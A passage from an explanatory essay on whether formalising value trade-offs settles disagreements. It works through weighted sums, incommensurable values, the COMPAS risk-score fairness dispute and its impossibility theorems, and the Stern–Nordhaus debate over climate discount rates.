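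Policymakers could put this choice to the public, but the way they ask will affect the answer. Many surveys ask how important each value is, and the analyst then converts every metric to a score from 0 to 100 and applies the stated weights. Suppose the riverside city does this for plans that cost between €10 million and €12 million and lead to between 0 and 50 deaths. A resident who rates money and lives as equally important has in effect agreed that 50 lives are worth €2 million, or €40,000 each. If someone adds a plan that costs €110 million, even one that nobody wants, the range of costs grows to €100 million, and the same resident, with the same opinion, now values a life at €2 million.

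The engineer Rogier Wolfert (2026) argues in *Monetisation and Cost Function Scalarisation Cannot Guarantee Valid Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* that such conversions model people's preferences, though engineers often treat them as technical steps. Putting two things on the same numerical scale does not show that people value a point of one as much as a point of the other. He makes the same point about money. If a project brings one person €1 million and does €1 million of harm to another, the two cancel in the accounts, but this doesn't show that the second person accepts the project. Wolfert proposes measuring what each person prefers and combining the preferences instead of the costs, which again raises the question of whose preferences count.

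A survey can avoid the problem of ranges by asking about the trade-off directly, for example how many more kilometres a liver should travel to reach a patient who is one point sicker. The answers have a definite meaning, and policymakers could adopt the middle one. As with a vote on NICE's threshold, the middle answer would depend on who took part, and patients in remote regions would probably name longer distances. The survey would also favour people willing to name an exchange rate over people who think distance should never count against a dying patient.

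*Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework (2026)* tries to accommodate this second group. It proposes that the people affected help set the weights for an AI system, but it treats dignity, justice, autonomy and privacy as limits on the weighting. Nobody may give any of these values a weight of zero, and a system that violates a minimum standard on any of them is excluded before scoring starts. Accuracy has no such protection, because the framework treats it as a means to other ends. A patient could reasonably object to that classification if a more private but less accurate system failed to detect their cancer.

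### What a sum cannot choose, and what absolute priority ignores

Even if everyone agreed on the weights, adding the weighted scores would still favour some options over others. Suppose three liver policies score (9, 1), (1, 9) and (4, 4) on lives saved and equality between regions. As with the earlier plans for safety and thrift, the compromise, (4, 4), cannot win under any weights if the scores are added. With an equally weighted geometric mean, the policies score 3, 3 and 4, so the compromise wins. UNDP made balance count for more in 2010, when it switched the Human Development Index from an arithmetic to a geometric mean.

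It's not obvious that a rule should choose the compromise. If the policymakers used the first policy in even months and the second in odd months, they would average 5 on both values, which beats 4 on both. Rejecting the compromise, as a weighted sum does, is right if the policies can be mixed this way and only the long-run averages matter. But some policies, such as building a storm barrier, can't be alternated by month, and patients might think it unfair for their chances to depend on the calendar. In those cases, it isn't a mistake to prefer the compromise, but no choice of weights would make a weighted sum select it.

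People who reject the weighted sum because it trades lives for money often want one value to have absolute priority, with the other used only to break ties. A policy that ranked liver patients by urgency and used distance only for ties would send a liver 3,000 kilometres to a patient with an urgency score of 34.1 rather than to a patient in the donor's own city with a score of 34.0. Exact ties are rare on a scale this fine, so the lower-priority value almost never affects the decision.

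Fixing the rule by counting small differences as ties can make it contradict itself. Suppose the city treats two plans as equally safe if their expected deaths differ by no more than five, and then picks the cheaper one.

| Plan | Expected deaths | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 100 | €30 million |
| High dikes | 104 | €20 million |
| Low dikes | 108 | €10 million |

High dikes beat the barrier because they are about as safe and cost less. Low dikes beat high dikes for the same reason. But the barrier beats low dikes because it prevents eight deaths, so every plan loses to another one.

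A more stable version gives a value priority only up to a minimum. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum holds that a just society must bring everyone up to a threshold on each of several central capabilities, and that plenty of one cannot replace another. This rules out trade-offs below the threshold, but above it the society again has to decide how much of one good to give up for another. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, set out when a single score is appropriate for an AI system: its designers must be able to measure the objectives and compare them on a common scale, the objectives must stay the same across situations, and trading them against each other must be legitimate. People who disagree about values often disagree about whether such trades are legitimate, so that condition cannot settle whether they should use a sum or a minimum.

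### Values without a common measure

Weighted sums and absolute priority both assume that there is a correct way to rank every pair of options. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin doubted this, arguing that many central values, such as liberty and equality, are incommensurable, meaning that no shared scale measures them both. They can also be incompatible, so that a society with more of one must have less of the other. Berlin thought that some of these conflicts are tragic, because even the best choice involves a loss that nothing can compensate for.

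Later philosophers distinguished lacking a common scale from being unable to compare. Joseph Raz held that people can sometimes make rough comparisons without such a scale. Ruth Chang argued that two options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equal. A resident might see the storm barrier, which protects everyone at great expense, and the buy-out, which is cheap but breaks up an old neighbourhood, in this way. She finds neither better as the plans stand, but she can still compare them, since she would be sure the barrier was better if the buy-out left the families homeless.

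A test distinguishes this from indifference. Suppose the barrier becomes €100,000 cheaper. If she had thought the two plans exactly equal, this small improvement would make her choose the barrier. If she still has no preference, the plans were never equal. Wang calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal, and calls the choice between them a hard choice. Some philosophers think that one option is always better or the two are equal, and that a choice is hard only because we don't know which. On their view there is a correct weight, and the resident has not discovered it. Wang rejects this, because the choice can stay hard even when the resident knows everything that will happen under each plan.

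A weighted sum cannot represent a hard choice, because it gives every option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Wang argues that computing the Pareto set does not help, because the set will contain the barrier and the buy-out along with pairs that the resident finds equally good and pairs where the choice is obvious, without distinguishing them. In Wang's example of an obvious choice, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be Pareto optimal. Wang notes that the same difficulty arises at every moment in self-driving cars, since engineers tune the weights on safety, comfort and progress until the car performs well in tests, and nobody claims that the resulting weights are a defensible way to distribute risk.

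This is an argument against using a single set of weights, and a formal framework can use more than one. Suppose the resident thinks any weight on benefit between 0.4 and 0.7 is reasonable, and counts one plan as better only if it scores higher at every weight in that range. Of the flood plans compared earlier, A scores 5.4 and B scores 6.6 at a weight of 0.4, but A scores 7.2 and B scores 6.3 at 0.7, so neither is better. Raising A's score by 0.1 doesn't change that, which is how a hard choice behaves in the test. Plan B beats plan C throughout the range, so the method can separate hard choices from easy ones. But someone has to set the ends of the range, and a neighbour who considered 0.3 reasonable would find the choice between B and C hard as well.

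Defenders of single weights reply that the city has to do something, and whatever it does will imply an exchange rate, as choosing plan A over plan B implied a weight on benefit above 4/7. On this view, a resident who says that no such rate exists is only refusing to acknowledge it. Economists who infer preferences from choices reason similarly. Wang points out that their method assumes people can rank every pair of options, so it cannot show that they can.

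The reply also claims more than a single choice can show. If the council chose A over B by tossing a coin, an observer who assumed a weighted sum would infer the same weight above 4/7, although no one on the council held it. The council might also debate for months and become convinced that the old neighbourhood must stay. Chang and Wang both think people can resolve hard choices this way, by coming to care more about one side. The weight an observer infers afterwards is then a result of the debate, so the council could not have looked it up beforehand.

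But the reply is right about the effects of a decision. UNDP did not believe that a year of a Zimbabwean's life was worth 51 cents a year, but a policy that traded life for income on those terms would still have counted as progress on its index. A patient who misses out on a liver because of the distance penalty does so whether the policymakers believed in the penalty, took it from a survey or chose it by tossing a coin. She can ask them to justify how much weight they gave distance against her urgency, and saying that they never meant to set a trade-off is not an adequate answer.

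## Is the choice of a metric a technical matter?

Weights can only be applied to what a metric records. NICE's QALYs, for example, record health but not exports. Someone has to choose what to record before anyone can argue about weights. That choice often looks like a job for statisticians because it involves definitions, data and formulas. A dispute in the United States over a score used to predict crime shows how far statistics can settle it.

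### Two ways to measure bias

COMPAS is a score that many American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Northpointe, since renamed equivant, bases it on a questionnaire about topics such as earlier arrests, crime among friends and family, work, housing and drug use. The questionnaire does not ask about race. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. In Broward County, Florida, judges use the score mainly to decide whether to release someone before trial.

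In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of 7,214 Broward defendants with whether they reoffended over the next two years. It treated a medium or high score, called a flag here, as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and counted a new arrest as reoffending (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). The table shows the results for Black and white defendants.

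| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who were flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who were not. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be flagged, and ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against black defendants.

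equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejects that conclusion "unequivocally". The company pointed to the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who went on to reoffend, which was similar for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, who did not work for the company, also defended COMPAS. They found that it was well calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

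ProPublica and Northpointe used the same table. ProPublica counted how many of the people who did not reoffend had been flagged, while Northpointe counted how many of the flagged people reoffended. A defendant who intends to stay out of trouble has reason to care about ProPublica's figure, and a judge looking at a flag has reason to care about Northpointe's.

Statisticians could settle some of the argument. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had applied a cut-off date wrongly, which left too many reoffenders in the data. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, but it lowers the predictive value, which is the share of all flagged defendants who reoffended. If the error rates stayed exactly the same, that share would fall from 61% to about 52%.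 Critics also thought that ProPublica should have counted only the highest scores as flags. When ProPublica tried this, the gap in false positives grew, and Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged.

It is harder to settle what "reoffending" should mean. ProPublica counted most new arrests, including those for minor offences, but a judge might think only violence justifies keeping someone in jail. COMPAS has a separate score for violent crime, but only 20% of its predictions of violence came true.

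Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. Suppose half the people in each of two groups commit a crime, and the police arrest 80% of the offenders in one group and 40% in the other. The arrest rates are then 40% and 20%. A perfect predictor of arrests would therefore make the first group look twice as dangerous as the second, and nobody could detect the mistake from the arrest data alone.

### Why the two demands conflict

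Northpointe could not have satisfied both standards by building a slightly better score. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that for any group

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value. The equation follows from the definitions, so it holds for every score and dataset.

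Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people each. In one group, 500 people reoffend. The score flags 70% of them, or 350 people. Because 70% of all flags are correct, the score must flag 500 people in total, including 150 who do not reoffend. The false positive rate is therefore 150 out of 500, or 30%.

In the other group, only 200 people reoffend. By the same steps, the score correctly flags 140 of them and wrongly flags 60 of the 800 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 7.5%. Someone who does not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in this one, although a flag is equally reliable in both.

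Flagging another 180 non-reoffenders in the second group would raise its false positive rate to 30%, the same as the first group's, but only 37% of the people flagged in the second group would then be reoffenders. It would also help nobody in the first group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, about being worse off than others, from non-comparative ones. A person in jail on a false flag may have both complaints, and wrongly flagging more people in the second group answers only the comparative one.

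The alternative is to flag fewer people in the first group. Lowering that group's false positive rate to 7.5% while keeping the PPV at 0.7 would mean failing to flag 82.5% of its reoffenders.

The base rates in the Broward data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With base rates that far apart, a score with equal predictive values for both groups must have at least one error rate that differs between them.

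Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related theorem about scores that express probabilities. They consider three conditions:

- In each group, the scores are calibrated: of the people who score 0.6, for example, 60% reoffend.
- Reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.
- Non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.

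A score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or it predicts everyone's behaviour perfectly. A short calculation shows why. Let y be the average score of a group's reoffenders and x the average score of everyone else in the group. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate:

$$p\,y + (1-p)\,x = p, \quad\text{so}\quad x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y)$$

If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless y is 1. In that case x is 0, so every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

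Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only when the data nearly fit one of those two special cases. The result applies to any method of scoring, so a judge who estimates risk without a computer faces the same conflict.

### What the mathematics leaves open

These results settled a factual question by showing that, except in special cases, no score can meet both sides' demands. Nobody can therefore fairly accuse Northpointe of failing to find one that does. But the results do not show which demand should be met for a score to be fair. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend how to resolve the conflict, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

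Choosing between the demands affects how long people spend in jail. Suppose a flag adds 30 days. Using a formula of Chouldechova's, the average difference between Black and white defendants who do not reoffend is

$$30 \times (0.4485 - 0.2345) \approx 6.4 \text{ days}$$

Someone who thinks innocent people should face the same risk of jail whatever their race will find this difference unacceptable. Someone who thinks judges should treat equally dangerous people alike may reply that removing it would mean jailing some people at a lower level of risk than others. More data about Broward County would not settle this disagreement.

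A developer may adopt one side's position without noticing. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, reports that machine learning models typically satisfy Northpointe's kind of standard by default. A team that trains a model only for accuracy will therefore tend to get similar predictive values and unequal error rates, even if nobody discusses fairness. Green adds that American anti-discrimination law would generally bar attempts to replace this standard with another. A public agency may therefore have little freedom to choose ProPublica's metric, though the statistics do not justify this legal constraint.

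A weaker demand than calibration might avoid the conflict with equal error rates. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a condition called Spanning, which every calibrated score meets and which is compatible with equal error rates even in non-trivial cases. But Spanning does not guarantee full calibration, so a judge who wants a score of 0.6 to mean a 60% chance for everyone would still give up that guarantee.

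Another approach is to judge a metric by its effects. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Goel and colleagues (2018) apply several popular fairness criteria to college admissions. They find that a college following these criteria could admit a less diverse and less academically prepared class than a college that aimed directly for diversity and preparation. One prominent criterion would force the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, regardless of grades. This is good evidence against imposing a criterion without checking its effects. However, the college still has to decide how much diversity matters relative to preparation, and people who disagree about that will assess the same effects differently.

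### Are the metrics requirements of fairness at all?

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that most of these criteria were never requirements of fairness. He imagines people who are each randomly given a coin and randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Each coin is labelled with its exact chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads the label, reports that chance as the person's score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Hedden concludes that the algorithm is perfectly fair, because nobody could predict better and it ignores which room a person is in.

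Suppose the coins then land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Wrong predictions | 4 | 8 |

The algorithm does worse in room B because more of the coins there are close to 50–50. It fails ProPublica's standard and Northpointe's standard of equal predictive value, even though the two rooms have equal base rates. Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria, and this fair algorithm violates all but one of them, calibration. If he is right, the theorems do not show that fairness is impossible, because fairness does not require most of the conditions that conflict.

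*People are not coins* (Viganò, Heitz and colleagues, 2022) replies that the argument does not carry over to most predictions about people. A coin's label describes that coin, whereas COMPAS scores a defendant using data on what happened to other people who resembled her. The paper argues that this difference matters morally, and that equal error rates may be necessary for fairness when a prediction rests on data about similar people, even if they are unnecessary in the coin case. A defendant can reasonably complain that other people's behaviour is counted against her, and more so if the resulting mistakes happen mostly to people of her race.

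Hedden anticipates part of this reply. He asks readers to take any well-calibrated algorithm, including one that predicts reoffending, and randomly assign the people it scores to two rooms. Error rates may differ between the rooms, but the algorithm does not treat anyone unfairly because of their room. This version doesn't depend on coins or labels, so it is a serious problem for anyone who thinks error rates must be equal between all groups.

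Hedden's case with randomly assigned rooms is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that error rates must be equal between groups with a history of oppression. Hedden grants that race, unlike a room number, has such a history and influences the features used in a prediction. One counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not a universal requirement, but a case with random rooms is not a counterexample to a requirement about race. Supporters of the narrower claim still have to explain why equal error rates are the right remedy for past oppression.

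Calibration can also hold in a system that looks grossly unfair. Suppose a court gives every Black defendant in the Broward data a score of 0.51 and every white defendant a score of 0.39, ignoring everything else about them. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but if the court detains everyone above 0.5, it will jail all the Black defendants and none of the white ones. Hedden can answer that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, which may also forbid using race to make the prediction. But he shows that these two requirements can conflict when group membership is the only information available. He would then be inclined to keep calibration, while someone else could reasonably prefer the ban on using race.

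### Reforms outside the score

Hedden accepts that a fair algorithm can be part of an unfair system. He compares such an algorithm to a charge for driving in a city at rush hour, which may be hard on poor commuters. The city could add exemptions, or keep the charge simple and cut income tax for low earners. Similarly, the best response to a risk score's unequal effects may be to leave the score alone and change something else.

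Green calls the usual method of assessing algorithmic fairness "formal algorithmic fairness" because it examines a single decision, such as whether to release a defendant, without considering what happens before and after it. A college that judges every applicant by the same test is fair in this formal sense, but it can still reproduce racial inequalities in schooling. Green proposes reducing both the social inequalities that influence decisions and the harm that unfavourable decisions cause.

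Either reform would weaken the mathematical conflict. In the example with base rates of 50% and 20%, the false positive rates were 30% and 7.5%. If better schools, housing or policing lowered the 50% base rate to 25%, that group's false positive rate would fall to 10% if PPV and FNR stayed the same.

Reducing the harm would make the remaining difference matter less. The federal courts have a risk score meant to direct support to people likely to reoffend. If a COMPAS flag led to help with work or housing instead of jail, Black defendants who were wrongly flagged would get help they didn't need. White defendants might then have the stronger complaint, even with the same error rates, because the score failed to flag 48% of White reoffenders and 28% of Black reoffenders.

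Green's argument is a strong criticism of how people frame the choice. A court that compares only two ways of scoring defendants leaves out other options, such as bail reform and housing. The argument is less convincing as a complete escape from the dilemma. Reducing inequality may take decades, and a judge who has to decide about a defendant tomorrow still needs some standard for the score, or for her own judgement if she sets the score aside. Green's approach also requires people to agree on which inequalities are unjust and how much to spend on reducing them, and many who disagreed about COMPAS would disagree about that too.

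### What the numbers mean

People who agree on what to measure can still combine the results in a way that makes no sense. Whether it makes sense to add two metrics depends on what the numbers mean. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) distinguishes three common kinds of scale.

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like places in a race. An interval scale also makes differences meaningful, but its zero is arbitrary. For example, 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, since the ratio changes when the temperatures are converted to 68 °F and 50 °F. A ratio scale, such as weight or length, has a meaningful zero, so one thing can be twice as heavy as another.

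Suppose the fairness scores of the city's four flood plans show only how the plans rank. The council could then replace 3, 6, 7 and 8 with 1, 6, 9 and 10, because the order is the same. But the results change, even with the original weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

| Plan | Benefit | Original fairness | Total | New fairness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 1 | 6.6 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6.3 | 9 | 6.9 |
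| C | 4 | 8 | 5.2 | 10 | 5.8 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 5.3 | 6 | 5.3 |

Plan B now ranks above plan A, although nobody has changed their mind about fairness or the weights. A weighted sum is therefore meaningless here unless the size of the gaps between fairness scores is meaningful.

COMPAS raises the same problem. Its scores, from 1 to 10, are deciles, which rank people in tenths, so an 8 does not mean twice the risk of a 4. ProPublica's error rates use only the order of the scores and a cut-off. But the conditions in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem involve averaging people's scores, so they need scores that represent probabilities and cannot be applied directly to COMPAS deciles.

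A weighted sum works on interval scales because moving the zero of a metric adds the same amount to every option's total, so their ranking stays the same. A geometric mean needs a meaningful zero, which is why UNDP's choice of a minimum income could change the value of a year of life so much in the poorest countries.

Values often come on different kinds of scale. Hedden and Nebel suggest that a person's welfare might include pleasure on a ratio scale, satisfied preferences on an interval scale, and the contemplation of beauty on an ordinal scale. One way to combine them is to treat everything as ordinal, which loses information. Another is to turn the ordinal ranking into points, for example by giving each option one point for every option it beats. The result then depends on which options are being compared. If the city added three plans that were fairer than A but less fair than D, the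 gap between A and D would grow from one point to four, though neither plan had changed.

The mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya proved that no rule for combining values measured on different kinds of scale can meet a set of conditions that each seem plausible. This might suggest that there is no overall welfare or overall best plan. Hedden and Nebel answer that the theorem relies on too strict a view of how measurement limits the ways of combining values. A quantity can usually be represented equally well on several scales, as length can in metres or feet. Nebel's *Utils and Shmutils* makes this point about well-being. A rule can allow for this if its constants change with the units. For example, a weight of 0.7 per thousand euros expresses the same judgement as a weight of 0.0007 per euro.

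Hedden and Nebel's answer leaves open many ways of combining scales, and they do not recommend one. A council that has only ranked its plans by fairness still has to decide how large the step from A to D is compared with the step from D to B. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that designers cannot make different values commensurable by mathematics alone and need to deliberate with the people a system affects. In the city, those people include the residents of the districts that plan A leaves exposed, who may think the step from A to D is by far the largest.

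## Does formalising ever narrow a disagreement?

If formalising only moved a disagreement, people who disagreed strongly about a policy would disagree just as strongly about the numbers in a formula for it. Climate economics offers a good test. The economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus drew opposed conclusions from the same formula, and researchers later asked more than 200 other experts what numbers they would put in it.

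### One formula and two climate policies

In 2006 Stern led a review for the British government that called for immediate and deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. The economist Nordhaus (2006) argued in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* that Stern's conclusions depended on a discount rate close to zero and would not hold under a different one.

A discount rate, like the interest rate in van Dantzig's dike model, converts future money into its value today. At 3% a year, £103 next year is worth £100 today. The rate matters a great deal for climate policy because people pay for the policy now and many of the benefits arrive decades later. According to *Debating Climate Economics* (2019), Stern's rate of 1.4% was much lower than the rates in traditional climate models.

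Economists often derive the rate from a rule named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

$$r = \rho + \eta g$$

Here r is the discount rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The rate of pure time preference, ρ (rho), is how much less a person's wellbeing counts for each year further in the future, purely because of the date. η (eta) sets how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. It is unrelated to the degree of catastrophe, which used the same symbol. An extra pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

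Stern set ρ at 0.1%, η at 1 and g at 1.3%. He thought people's wellbeing should count equally whenever they live, and included the 0.1% only because humanity might not survive to enjoy the benefits. Most of his discounting therefore comes from growth. After a century at 1.3% a year, people would be about 3.6 times richer, so an extra pound would be worth 27% as much to them as to us. The small chance of extinction lowers this to 25%.

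Nordhaus set ρ at 1.5% and η at 2. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) puts his long-term discount rate at 4.5%, which corresponds to growth of 1.5% a year. With growth of 2%, the same ρ and η would give 5.5%. The next table shows what $1 trillion of damage in 100 years is worth today under each set of inputs, and how that value changes when Stern's inputs are replaced with Nordhaus's one at a time.

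| Inputs | ρ | η | g | r | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's growth | 0.1% | 1 | 1.5% | 1.6% | $204 billion |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's η | 0.1% | 2 | 1.3% | 2.7% | $70 billion |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's ρ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $63 billion |
| Nordhaus, long-term | 1.5% | 2 | 1.5% | 4.5% | $12 billion |
| Nordhaus, with 2% growth | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4.7 billion |

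Growth is the only factual forecast among the three inputs, and it explains little of the huge gap. Even if the two men had agreed on growth of 1.3%, Nordhaus would have valued the damage at only $18 billion. The formula therefore shows that most of the gap comes from ρ and η.

Once critics knew where the difference lay, they could test each number on simpler cases. In a passage quoted in the Cato Institute's *nordhaus vs stern*, Nordhaus imagines a "wrinkle" in the climate that will destroy 0.01% of the world's output every year from 2200. He calculated that Stern's method would justify paying 15% of the world's consumption today, about $7 trillion, to remove it. He found this absurd. The sum is so large because the damage grows with the economy. When η is 1, this growth cancels the part of the discount rate that comes from economic growth, leaving only the 0.1%. But a higher ρ has strange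 results too. At 1.5%, a person's suffering in 200 years counts for about a twentieth of the same suffering today.

Stern and Nordhaus also disagreed about what the discount rate represents. Stern treated it as a judgement about what the present owes the future. Nordhaus wanted it to match the returns people actually earn on investments, since money spent on the climate could be invested elsewhere, and he chose ρ and η to fit those returns. For him, 1.5% was part of a description of how people behave. Both used the same symbols, so a reader would not have found this second dispute from the formula alone.

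Stern (2008) later gave the formula a smaller role, saying in *The Economics of Climate Change* that models of this kind can clarify trade-offs but are too sensitive to ethical assumptions to be the main basis for policy. He relied more on the risk of extreme warming. He estimated a 47% chance that the world would eventually warm by more than 5 °C if greenhouse gases levelled off at 750 parts per million, and a 7% chance if they levelled off at 550. He put the cost of staying below the lower level at around 1% of world output a year. Someone who disliked his discount rate could still think that worth spending. But anyone who accepts this argument has to choose a threshold, by deciding whether a 7% chance is low enough.

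### What economists would accept

Stern and Nordhaus both held unusually firm positions. To find out how far other experts disagreed, Drupp and colleagues identified 627 scholars who had published on discounting in leading economics journals since 2000. In 2014 they asked these scholars to advise an imaginary international organisation on public projects whose effects would last more than 100 years. They analysed responses from 197 experts, 185 of whom gave numbers. The experts assigned a separate value to each part of the Ramsey rule, recommended a discount rate, and stated the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending.

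| | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, ρ | 0% | 0.5% | 8% |
| Value of money to richer people, η | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Growth, g | −2% | 1.6% | 5% |
| Recommended discount rate | 0% | 2% | 10% |

The experts disagreed about every part of the rule, but 77% of them could accept a discount rate of 2%, more than could accept any other rate. Stern's 1.4% was acceptable to 58%, and Nordhaus's 4.5% to 31%. Many experts who would have chosen different rates could therefore have supported the same recommendation, which is good evidence that disagreement about inputs does not always carry over fully to the conclusion.

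For 92% of the experts in the survey, the acceptable range overlapped the interval from 1% to 3%, but those ranges need not overlap each other. An expert who accepted 0% to 1% and another who accepted 3% to 7% would both count towards the 92%. Experts could still disagree seriously about rates within the interval, because $1 trillion in 100 years is worth $370 billion today at 1% and $52 billion at 3%. *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, by Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, reports that New York State raised its estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide from $40 to $125 by using a rate of 2% instead of 3%.

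The experts did not reach 2% by using the Ramsey rule either. When Drupp and colleagues put each expert's own inputs into the rule, the average result was about 3.5%, more than a percentage point above the average rate the experts recommended. The two rates matched for only 36 experts. Many experts had reasons that the simple rule leaves out. Some wanted a lower rate because growth is uncertain, and others because clean rivers and forests will become more valuable as they become scarcer. The rule gave the experts a common question to answer, but it does not explain why so many of them could accept 2%.

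The old division between Stern and Nordhaus was still visible. The experts said how much weight a government should give to justice towards future generations and how much to expected financial returns. On average, an expert who relied entirely on returns would recommend a discount rate about two percentage points higher than one who relied entirely on justice. But 80% thought both should count, so few experts relied entirely on one.

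The agreement also depends on who took part. Of those who gave numbers, 167 were men and 16 were women, and only 14 worked outside Europe and the Americas. Experts in Europe recommended 1.91% on average, and those elsewhere 2.60%. The trillion dollars of damage is worth about twice as much today at the European rate as at the other. Eleven of the 13 experts on a panel that had advised the US Environmental Protection Agency on discounting gave numbers in the survey, and their median was 3%. An agency that consulted only this panel could have concluded that the expert consensus was 3%.

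### The same number for different reasons

Economists have no special authority on what the present owes the future, so Nesje and colleagues put the same questions to 46 philosophers who had written about discounting, and 29 replied. The philosophers recommended an average rate of 2.27%, the same as the economists. All but one of those who gave an acceptable range included 2% in it.

The two groups valued the future differently, but their differences largely cancelled out. The median philosopher had a lower ρ than the median economist, 0.075% against 0.5%, which makes the future count for more. The philosopher also had a higher η, 1.25 against 1, which makes richer people's gains count for less and so lowers the value of benefits to a richer future. If consumption grows at 1.7% a year, which was the economists' average forecast, the Ramsey rule gives

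$$0.075 + 1.25 \times 1.7 = 2.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5 + 1 \times 1.7 = 2.2$$

so both would discount at 2.2%. In an updated version of Nordhaus's climate model, both sets of values led to policies that limited warming to about 1.4 °C by the end of the century.

This agreement depends on the growth forecast. If growth stopped, η would no longer matter, and the rates would fall to 0.075% and 0.5%. Damage of $1 trillion in 100 years would then be worth $928 billion today to the philosopher and $607 billion to the economist. One philosopher in the survey expected growth between 2% and −2%. When people agree because their different values happen to balance, new facts can make them disagree again even if no one's values change.

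The sample was also small, with only 15 philosophers giving any numbers and as few as 10 answering some questions. Nesje and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' recommended rates, but a test with so few answers can easily miss a real difference. The philosophers who gave no numbers may also be the ones who disagreed most. Several who commented thought a discount rate was the wrong way to think about duties to future people. Their objections do not appear in an average of the rates others recommended.

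### Choices that the dispute does not affect

People who disagree about the discount rate may still agree on decisions that do not depend on it. In the simplest cases, one option is better in every respect, as plan B was better than plan D. If two programmes cut the same emissions in the same years and have the same side effects, Stern and Nordhaus would both choose the cheaper one. This helps explain why both favoured a carbon price. It encourages companies to make the cheapest cuts first, which is attractive at any discount rate, so the two economists disagreed about how high the price should be and how fast it should rise.

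However, when people consider more values, fewer options are worse than another in every respect. If the cheaper programme relied on nuclear power, someone who objected to nuclear waste could reasonably prefer the other one.

An option can also come out ahead at every disputed setting without being better in every respect, as plan B did against plan C at every weight between 0.4 and 0.7. For example, a project might cost $100 million today and prevent damage at a single future date. Someone who uses Stern's discount rate of 1.4% and someone who uses Nordhaus's long-term rate of 4.5% will both reject the project if it prevents too little damage and both accept it if it prevents enough, so they disagree only when the amount falls between their two thresholds.

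| When the project prevents the damage | Both reject it below | Both accept it above |
|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | $115 million | $155 million |
| In 50 years | $200 million | $903 million |
| In 100 years | $402 million | $8.2 billion |

For a project with benefits in ten years, the dispute over discounting hardly matters. When the benefits are a century away, one side would fund a vast range of projects that the other would refuse. Agreeing that the rate should lie between 1% and 3% would narrow the disputed range for the 100-year project to between $270 million and $1.9 billion.

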